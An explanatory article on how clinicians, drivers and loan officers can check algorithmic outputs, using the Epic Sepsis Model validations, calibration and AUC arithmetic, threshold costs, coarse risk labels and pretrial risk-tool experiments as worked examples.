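# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: what clinicians, drivers and loan officers can and cannot check

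## What a person must know to check a model

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions makes a person responsible for catching a computer system's mistakes before they do harm. Hospitals, carmakers and banks all rely on it. A model is a program that turns data about a case into an estimate or an action. A person, usually called the human in the loop, approves, corrects or supervises the model's output before or while it takes effect.

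Definitions of a "human in the loop" vary somewhat. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* reserves the phrase "human-on-the-loop" for staff who oversee a system that acts without asking them first. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone with a part in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including supervisors. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the laws they surveyed often put people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do the job.

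Besides the person in the loop, the organisations that usually matter are the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, which puts it to use. The end-user is the person who acts on the output in a particular case.

### Three end-users

A physician on a hospital ward sees a sepsis alert on her screen. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and prompt treatment with antibiotics and fluids lowers the risk of death. The alert comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic builds into its electronic medical records. Version 2 of the model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears once the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The physician can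 go to the bedside, read the chart and order blood cultures, but she probably does not know how many of the last hundred alerts were right.

In a partly automated car, the system acts first and the driver has to step in. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes of Ford cars running BlueCruise, which steers the car along its lane and controls its speed. The driver must watch the road and detect hazards. The NTSB recounted that one of these cars hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of an interstate highway in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024. Neither the driver nor the automation braked or tried to steer around it, CNN (2026) reported. A private driver like this one has no deployer to set thresholds or keep accuracy records for her.

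Suppose a loan officer opens an application from a bakery owner. The screen shows a credit grade of 4 out of 6, a risk band that covers a range of estimated default probabilities. The officer also has the bakery's accounts and bank statements, and can telephone the owner. It will take years of repayments to find out whether the grade was right, and if she refuses the loan, nobody may ever know. Researchers often use loan decisions to study how people work with algorithms. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, lists loan approval and loan risk among the tasks studied.

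### Checking a case and checking the model

Checking a case means using other evidence about that case to judge whether one output is right. In an example from *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid nodule by ultrasound and sees a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. Because she has examined the nodule herself and is trained to interpret what she sees, she can at least tell that something is wrong.

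How much a person can check depends on the evidence available to her. A driver watching the road can see a stopped car directly, but she has only seconds to react. A physician can examine the patient, while the model has only the record. If she just rereads the vital signs and laboratory results that went into the score, however, her agreement with it adds little. A loan officer can find out that a bakery's accounts are wrong or that it has just lost its largest customer, but she cannot observe a default that has not happened yet.

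Checking the model means judging how often its outputs are right across many cases of a given kind. When the endocrinologist and the tool disagree, she needs to know how often it has been right when it contradicted a specialist about similar nodules, so that she can decide between her own judgment and the tool's flag. She can't learn this by examining the nodule more closely, because it takes a long series of such disagreements, each followed up until the correct answer is known.

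Hospitals can collect this kind of evidence through silent deployment, in which the software logs its outputs without showing them to staff, and analysts later compare the log with what happened to the patients. Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

### Accuracy on 100 patients

Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of those stays. With the alert threshold at a score of 25, and with the results scaled down and rounded to 100 patients, the outcome looks like this:

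| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| No alert | 1 | 85 | 86 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model flags, is 2 of 3 here and 62% in the full data. Specificity, the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged, is 85 of 97, or 88%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, matters most to a physician looking at an alert, and it is only 2 of 14, or about 14%.

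Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients had sepsis and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity. It would flag 20 of those 30 and about 9 of the other 70, so roughly 69% of its alerts would be correct. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is a poor guide when the condition is rare. The model in the table classifies 87 patients correctly, but a useless model that never raised an alert would classify 97 correctly.

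Discrimination is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Its standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the AUC is the chance that the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 3 × 97 = 291 such pairs. Ranked by the alert, the patient with sepsis is ahead in 170 pairs, behind in 12 and tied in 109, so the AUC is (170 + 54.5) / 291, or 0.77. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 using the full score from 0 to 100, which separates patients more finely than a yes-or-no alert.

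Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the screen showed a 14% risk of sepsis for each of the 14 patients with alerts, about two should have sepsis, and two do. If it showed 50% instead, a reader would expect seven. The patients' ranking, and therefore the model's discrimination, would be unchanged, but anyone who relied on the 50% figure would overestimate the risk.

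All these figures count a whole hospital stay as one case, but physicians see alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked each hour of a stay for whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%. At that rate there are 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when they counted by stay. Readers therefore need to know what was counted in order to interpret an accuracy figure.

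The same table shows why personal experience is a weak way to check a model. If the physician follows up her last 14 alerts and finds that two were right, a standard 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from about 2% to 43%, so the alert could be nearly worthless or rather good. Estimating the value to within five percentage points takes around 185 alerts with known outcomes. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because a missed case sets off no alert for her to follow up. An estimate within ten points requires about 90 patients with sepsis, which means tracking more than 2,700 hospital stays if 3.3% involve sepsis.

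Users' own reactions can also distort the outcomes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same Epic model at four US health systems where it was already raising alerts. Their definition of sepsis, a common one in research, relies partly on whether staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. A physician who orders both because of an alert can therefore help make that alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, but this is only mildly reassuring because an older version had already been raising alerts at all four sites.

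### What a complete check requires

A user who wanted to check a model properly, and then act on the result, would need all of the following.

- The meaning of the output. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. A forecast also needs a time limit. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, note that early-warning models usually look between 4 and 24 hours ahead. For a credit grade, the user would need to know what counts as a default, and over how many years.
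- How often the output is right for cases like this one. Averages can hide large differences. At the same threshold, Tuttle and colleagues found that the sepsis model caught 35% of cases in patients under 34 and 67% in patients over 69. In the older group it also raised alerts for about a third of the patients who did not have sepsis, compared with under 1% in the younger group.
- Where somebody tested it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one health system and at 37 in another. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right, depending on the site. A physician who moves between these hospitals and carries her sense of a "high" score with her will go wrong.
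- Whether it has changed. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using version 2 as of August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran version 1, which did worse at every site in their study. Accuracy can also drift, meaning that it changes over time as patients, borrowers, data or practices change, even if nobody touches the software.
- How it fails. The sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap. Pilots get this kind of information as a matter of course. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, point out that automatic landing systems come with certified limits on crosswind and other conditions, and that pilots may not use them outside those limits. They see no comparable boundaries yet for generative AI in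 medicine.
- Enough time and authority to act. Duke Health's *Comment*, on oversight of medical AI, lists time to assess outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene alongside knowledge of the system. Authority on paper may not be enough. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, the clinician who overrides the tool has to document and justify the decision, and faces liability if the nodule proves to be cancer.

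Having the relevant information is not enough to check a model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection problem in which the relevant cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A warning about blood counts on page 30 of a manual meets only the first of these conditions.

People also tend to check less once a machine has given an answer, accepting its output instead of looking for evidence themselves. This tendency is called automation bias. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workload, which are also common reasons for buying the software.

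### Why institutions put a person there

Crootof and colleagues count nine reasons for placing a human in the loop, among them preserving jobs and slowing a process down. The most obvious is to catch the system's errors. Their cautionary example is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud and, if they did not respond, to garnish their wages. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, but the comparison suggests that reviewers helped and still let many errors through.

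The law is another reason to have a person check a model. According to the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*, European Union rules require healthcare facilities to designate qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system. Toro-Tobon reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization also recommend review by clinicians. Having a named reviewer also means that someone is accountable for the result.

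These reasons apply whether or not the person has the information listed above. Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, has since argued that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician may be unable to inspect the training data or detect drift independently, and concludes that developers and hospitals should share the responsibility. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the needed information reaches the end-user, what she does with it, and what she can fairly be held responsible for without it, all of which differ between a ward, a car and a bank.

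## Calibration and local accuracy

A model is calibrated if, for every predicted probability s, the outcome occurs in a fraction s of the cases given that score: P(outcome | score = s) = s. Calibration describes groups of cases, so one default does not refute a stated risk of 5%.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose the bakery owner's bank shows default probabilities instead of grades, and an analyst follows 1,000 loans until each borrower repays or defaults.

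| Stated risk | Loans | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 36 | 6% | 1 point |
| 20% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here all three points lie above it, so the model understates risk, especially for the riskiest loans. Real models produce many scores, so analysts either group similar scores into bins or fit a smooth curve. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise curve. At the 3.3% sepsis rate of the Boston-area hospitals, it would take about 6,000 stays to reach 200 sepsis cases.

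Two numbers summarise how far the points stray from the diagonal. Analysts fit the equation

logit P(outcome) = α + β × logit(stated risk),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The calibration slope is β, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme: the high ones are too high and the low ones too low. For the calibration intercept, analysts fix β at 1 and estimate α alone, as *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* sets out. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the model overstates risk on average.

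Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When applied to 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. With a slope of 1, an intercept of −1.04 would mean that a stated risk of 50% corresponded to an observed rate of about 26%. With an intercept of 0, a slope of 0.63 would mean that stated risks of 90% and 10% corresponded to observed rates of about 80% and 20%. Slopes below 1 are typical of overfitting, in which a model has picked up random noise in its training data along with the real patterns.

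A model can have a good calibration intercept and slope but a poor calibration curve, because errors at some scores can offset errors at others. Even a model with a perfect curve can be wrong for subgroups of patients who share a score. If a model gives everyone a 10% risk, and the true rate is 5% in young patients and 15% in an equal number of old patients, the average rate is 10% and the curve's single point lies exactly on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues reserve the term "strong calibration" for risks that are right for every combination of patient characteristics, and consider it a utopian goal.

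Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram as the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the number of cases at each score. For the 1,000 loans, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 percentage points, or 0.056. ECE is popular because it is compact, but it doesn't show whether the stated risks are too high or too low. Here it also obscures a 20-point gap in the group where a loan officer most needs a reliable number.

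Binning can also hide errors. Suppose 100 borrowers have a stated risk of 5%, another 100 have a stated risk of 15%, and ten in each group default. Both stated risks are off by five percentage points, but an analyst who puts all 200 borrowers in one bin will compare an average prediction of 10% with a default rate of 10% and find no error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this kind of cancellation. Narrower bins reduce it, but each holds fewer cases, so chance alone produces gaps between predicted and actual rates. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this trade-off. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate a squared version of ECE from finite data without making some assumptions. Two vendors' ECE figures are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same method on similar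 data.

A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that assigns every patient a 3.3% risk has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish the patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The opposite failure, good discrimination with poor calibration, is more common in practice because developers usually advertise discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues compare QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and Framingham 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overstated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. A buyer who chose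 by AUC would therefore pick the model that labels nearly twice as many men "high risk".

The AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. The choice of modelling technique alone can cause poor calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared several techniques for predicting deep vein thrombosis and found that models with similar AUCs could differ substantially in calibration.

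### One test in three settings

A model can also lose its calibration when it is used somewhere the condition is rarer. One example is a test with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity, applied to 10,000 people in each of three settings.

| Share with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 550 | 90% |
| 5% | 485 | 1,045 | 32% |
| 1% | 97 | 1,089 | 8% |

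The general formula, with π for the share of people who have the condition, is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The effect of a flag is easier to see in odds. Wherever the test is used, a flag multiplies the odds of having the condition by 97/11, or about 8.8. If the odds were even before the flag, they become 8.8 to 1. If they were 1 to 99, they become 8.8 to 99, so the condition is still unlikely.

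All three rows have the same sensitivity and specificity, and the yes-or-no flag has an AUC of 0.93 in each. A user who knows only these figures cannot tell whether a flag is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

If the developer built the model in the first setting and the screen prints "90%" beside each flag, that number should be 32% in the second setting. If only prevalence has changed, subtracting the logarithm of 19, about 2.94, from the log-odds of every stated risk fixes the error. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, to the calibration intercept, as a starting point when updating a model for a new site.

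Medical AI research often uses data in which about half the cases are positive. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, caution that models for Alzheimer's disease with accuracies near 99% may do much worse in memory clinics, where patients have mixed conditions and uncertain diagnoses. Any drop would be partly because positive cases are rarer and partly because these patients are harder to classify.

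### Why accuracy changes between sites and subgroups

The table held sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they change too, sometimes enough to reverse the effect of prevalence. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, alerts were right less often for patients over 69 than for those under 34 (14% against 23%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%). This was because so many older patients without sepsis also had high scores. The figure for the younger patients is uncertain, as only 54 of them had sepsis. Performance was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

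Case mix, the range of patients or borrowers a model is used on, explains much of this variation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of the Epic model silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC was 0.89 for all visits, but about two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Ward physicians treat these admitted patients, nearly all of whom are ill, and the model has more trouble distinguishing which of them have sepsis.

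A similar pattern appears between health systems. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92 at the two sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department. At two large referral centres, where more cases developed later in the stay, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.85. Sepsis that starts in hospital tends to be more complicated and harder to predict.

Laboratory values also vary with the test kit, and two operators may measure the same ultrasound image differently. Delays matter too. The sepsis model has a gap in coverage during the first hour, before a blood count is available, and this gap included 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan but only 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

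The definition of the outcome can also change a model's measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same visits and the same scores. The share of visits counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition used for US hospital quality reporting gave the highest AUC and the fewest sepsis cases. A physician who reads "AUC 0.94" in a brochure needs to know which patients the developer counted as having sepsis.

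Changes in treatment can make a well-calibrated model out of date. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of in vitro fertilisation, where European clinics have moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time, and better freezing methods have led them to store more for later. Both changes can alter the chance that a treatment leads to a birth, which is what the models predict.

Drift can also be sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed version 1 of the Epic model through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may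 have been correct, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and their remaining patients were sicker. Dutta and colleagues, however, detected no drift in version 2 between March and August 2024.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, 2018 to 2026

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

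In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning a test on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. They used 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUC was 0.63, and the researchers judged the model's calibration poor. With the alert threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were right. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, about 7% of all those with sepsis.

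Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before deployment. It added that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The objection is partly right about the 12% figure, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. Nor does the objection explain the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds.

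Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures seems to come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question. He said the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing" (Tech Brew, 2021).

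Later work supported this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study, in which the model did no better than chance using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By contrast, Dutta and colleagues note that at another hospital, researchers who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

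A physician using the model in 2020 could have known fairly little of this. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but the Michigan researchers criticised it as proprietary and opaque. Even if she had found the information sheet, she could not have worked out from its AUC how many alerts on her ward were correct. She would probably have noticed that most alerts were false, but not that the model gave no alert for two thirds of sepsis cases. Nurses at Michigan noticed the surge of alerts in spring 2020, and the hospital paused them that April. Researchers found the missed cases only by analysing tens of thousands of records.

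Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the type of model and let hospitals train it on their own patients. It also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a spokesperson as saying that this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model.

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients in 2023 to 2025. Across the four health systems, AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. A 2025 study in one emergency department, which Dutta and colleagues cite, found an AUC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1. This time the results also supported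 the developer's claims. Epic had told Wong and colleagues to expect AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86.

Version 2 also depends less on what clinicians have already worked out. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. When Dutta and colleagues cut off the data at the first culture or antibiotic order, the AUC fell slightly under the quality-reporting definition of sepsis and not at all under the other two. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the data at the first lactate test, which physicians often order when they suspect sepsis.

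Calibration is still a weak point. Dutta and colleagues divided the scores by 100, treated them as probabilities and found a calibration error of 0.05. Only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, so the typical error was larger than the average risk. No threshold produced alerts that were right more than half the time. The miscalibration is partly a matter of labelling, because Epic doesn't present the score as a probability, but a physician who sees an 80 on her screen may well read it as an 80% chance of sepsis.

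The best-balanced threshold in that study was a score of 9, which caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits. Of those flags, 11% were right, close to the 12% that the Michigan team found for version 1, although the new model catches far more cases. Sepsis was less than half as common among these visits as in the Michigan study, which lowers the share of correct flags. A physician who judged the two versions by how often their alerts were false might conclude that nothing had improved.

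### How often anyone checks

Many published models come without calibration results. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found that 12 had assessed calibration. The share was higher in cardiology, where *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* found that 31 of 69 studies reported some measure of it. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found calibration reported for 9 of 45 models that predict sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery. Only 15 of those 45 were tested on later patients, at another centre or by independent researchers. Only this outside testing could show that one model's AUC fell from 0.78 in its developers' data to 0.60 elsewhere, while another's barely changed.

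*Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* similarly found one externally validated model among 26 studies. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review of 91 studies, found that the most common methodological concern was failure to assess calibration. It also found that the developers of 83% of the models had not published them in a form that others could apply to new patients, so outsiders could not check the models' calibration themselves.

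Many of these research models will never reach a patient, so hospital surveys are a better guide to what users face. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed 2024 survey answers from 2,174 US hospitals. Among those using predictive models, 66% said they had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data. About 53% had tested most or all for bias, and a similar share monitored them after deployment. A third did none of these for most of their models.

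Those figures are probably too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond. The survey also asked about accuracy in general, so a hospital that had calculated an AUC but never checked calibration could answer yes. Use of these models is still growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI to predict inpatients' risks. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from their medical records software supplier.

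Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, wants vendors to make explicit promises about calibration, which hospitals would then verify. Verification takes staff and data that many hospitals lack. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an earlier survey in which rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to evaluate their models locally. These hospitals' patients may also differ most from those at the large academic centres where researchers tend to develop and test such models.

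## Coarse risk scores and alerts

Software usually converts a model's probability into something shorter before a user sees it. For example, hospital software that treats any sepsis risk of 30% or more as "high" would convert a patient's estimated risk of 34% to "high".

| Step | What the screen shows | What the user can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 34% | How much data the estimate rests on |
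| Band | 30–100% | Whether the risk is 34% or 94% |
| Label | "High risk" | Where the band begins and ends |
| Colour | Red | Whether red stands for a probability, a rank or an instruction |
| Alert | A pop-up or nothing | All differences among patients without a pop-up |

Bands also exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. Patients at 29% and 31% risk get different labels, while patients at 31% and 94% get the same one. Alerts discard the most information, because most patients never trigger one. With the Epic Sepsis Model's threshold at 25, neither a score of 2 nor a score of 24 triggers an alert.

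Scales like these are common. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) mentions a dental platform that shows disease risk in three coloured bands, and the scores from 1 to 6 that some US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for criminal courts, reports deciles from 1 to 10 and labels them low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). A decile is a rank within a reference group, so a defendant in decile 8 scored higher than about 70% of that group. A judge can't tell from this rank how many people in decile 8 go on to reoffend. If reoffending halved across the whole group, everyone could keep the same decile.

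Ranks are especially misleading when the outcome is rare. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a critique of criminal justice risk tools, gives an example in which 4.9% of people fail to appear in court. Even a "high-risk" group with three times that rate would turn up about 85% of the time. The same critique reports that agencies often adjust a tool's predictions until the spread of risk levels roughly matches the one they want or expect. The number of people labelled "high risk" then partly reflects the agency's expectations.

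### The cost judgment in a threshold

Any threshold for action implies a view about which error is worse. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true case, compared with missing it, and C the cost of acting on a false one. If the probability p is calibrated, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which means when p is above C / (B + C). A threshold of 30% therefore makes sense if catching one true case is worth about 2.3 false alarms. If a false alarm does as much harm as a caught case does good, the threshold should be 50%. For a lender who loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the chance of repayment should be at least 91% before it approves.

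The user rarely sees why a threshold was chosen, and sometimes there was no reason. A hospital might set its sepsis alert at a predicted risk of 30% because missed sepsis kills people, or because nurses complained about the number of alerts at 20%. According to *Forks Over Knives*, the cutoffs that turn probabilities into risk levels in criminal justice are usually not based on legal or theoretical considerations.

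The user may have good reason to weigh the errors differently from whoever set the alert threshold. A physician might accept many false alarms if the next step is a blood test, but far fewer if it is a drug with serious side effects. She could apply her own threshold if she saw a probability of 34%, but with only a red label she has to accept the hospital's threshold or guess.

### Two sites with the same label

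Suppose two hospitals use the same model and label every risk of 30% or more "high". The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, but their high-risk patients differ.

| | Patients at 35% risk | Patients at 90% risk | Expected cases per 100 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 | 20 | 28 + 18 = 46 | 46% |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 | 7 + 72 = 79 | 79% |

A physician who trained at hospital B would learn that "high risk" patients usually have the condition. If she moved to hospital A and kept that expectation, she would be wrong more often than right. If a treatment were worthwhile only above a 50% risk, treating everyone with the label would be unnecessary for 80 of every 100 patients at hospital A and 20 of every 100 at hospital B. If her screen showed the probabilities, she could separate the two groups at either hospital.

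A clinician cannot learn from experience that a "high risk" label is wrong, because the label is not tied to any particular frequency of the condition. If 9 of her first 20 high-risk patients at hospital A have the condition, that is consistent with the label, but so is 2 of 20 if the condition is rare enough in other patients. If the screen also showed "79%", 9 of 20 would be strong evidence of a problem, because a result that low would occur less than once in 1,000 times if the true rate were 79%. To make this comparison, she would still need to find out what happened to all 20 patients.

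The mix of high-risk patients at a single hospital could also shift over time from hospital B's to hospital A's, and the label would stay the same.

A simple scale can still show the frequencies. *FasterRisk* (2022), which presents a method for building point scores from data, includes a scorecard for breast lesions that lists a probability of malignancy for each total, from 6.0% to 71.4%. A clinician can add up the points by hand and read off the risk. Long before, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave parole candidates between 0 and 21 points and tied each score to a probability of success or failure.

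### Pretrial risk scores

Stating a number helps only if people can use it. In an early test, Green and Chen (2019, *Disparate Interactions*) built a risk tool from US Department of Justice records on 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% were rearrested or failed to appear in court. The tool used five facts about each defendant, such as age and prior convictions. It was well calibrated but had an AUC of only 0.67, similar to that of tools courts were using.

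In June 2018, 554 online participants each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10%. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw the tool's estimate, rounded to the nearest 10%. Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so a perfect answer scores 1. They also counted false positives, using a prediction of 50% as the cut-off.

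| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool helped, but 64% of the participants who saw it scored worse than it did, and only 24% scored better. If the defendants in the experiment violated at about the same rate as the full set, someone who knew only that rate and answered "30%" every time, ignoring the profiles, would have scored about 0.79. The average participant with the tool did no better than that, and the tool itself did only modestly better.

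Participants also rated the tool's accuracy, but their ratings had no significant relationship to its average score, which varied from 0.69 to 0.91 between participants depending on which 25 defendants they saw. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions did slightly worse. The main task did not show participants what the defendants had gone on to do, so they could not measure accuracy, which makes these results weaker evidence against human oversight than they seem.

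In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen report a second experiment, run in March 2019, with 1,156 participants in a pretrial setting and 732 in a lending setting. Each participant made predictions for 40 cases, and some learned the outcome after every prediction. Those participants still could not judge the tool's accuracy, and in the pretrial setting their predictions were no better than those of participants who had no tool. Forty cases is a small sample for checking a model, but it is more feedback than most judges get.

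Participants in the first experiment also used the tool differently depending on the defendant's race. When the tool's estimate was higher than the average prediction made without it, seeing the estimate moved their predictions 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. The tool did not use race, so a test of the tool alone could not have found this difference.

The participants were online workers, and *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that their results may not carry over to judges, because they are not representative of experts and only make predictions, whereas judges make decisions.

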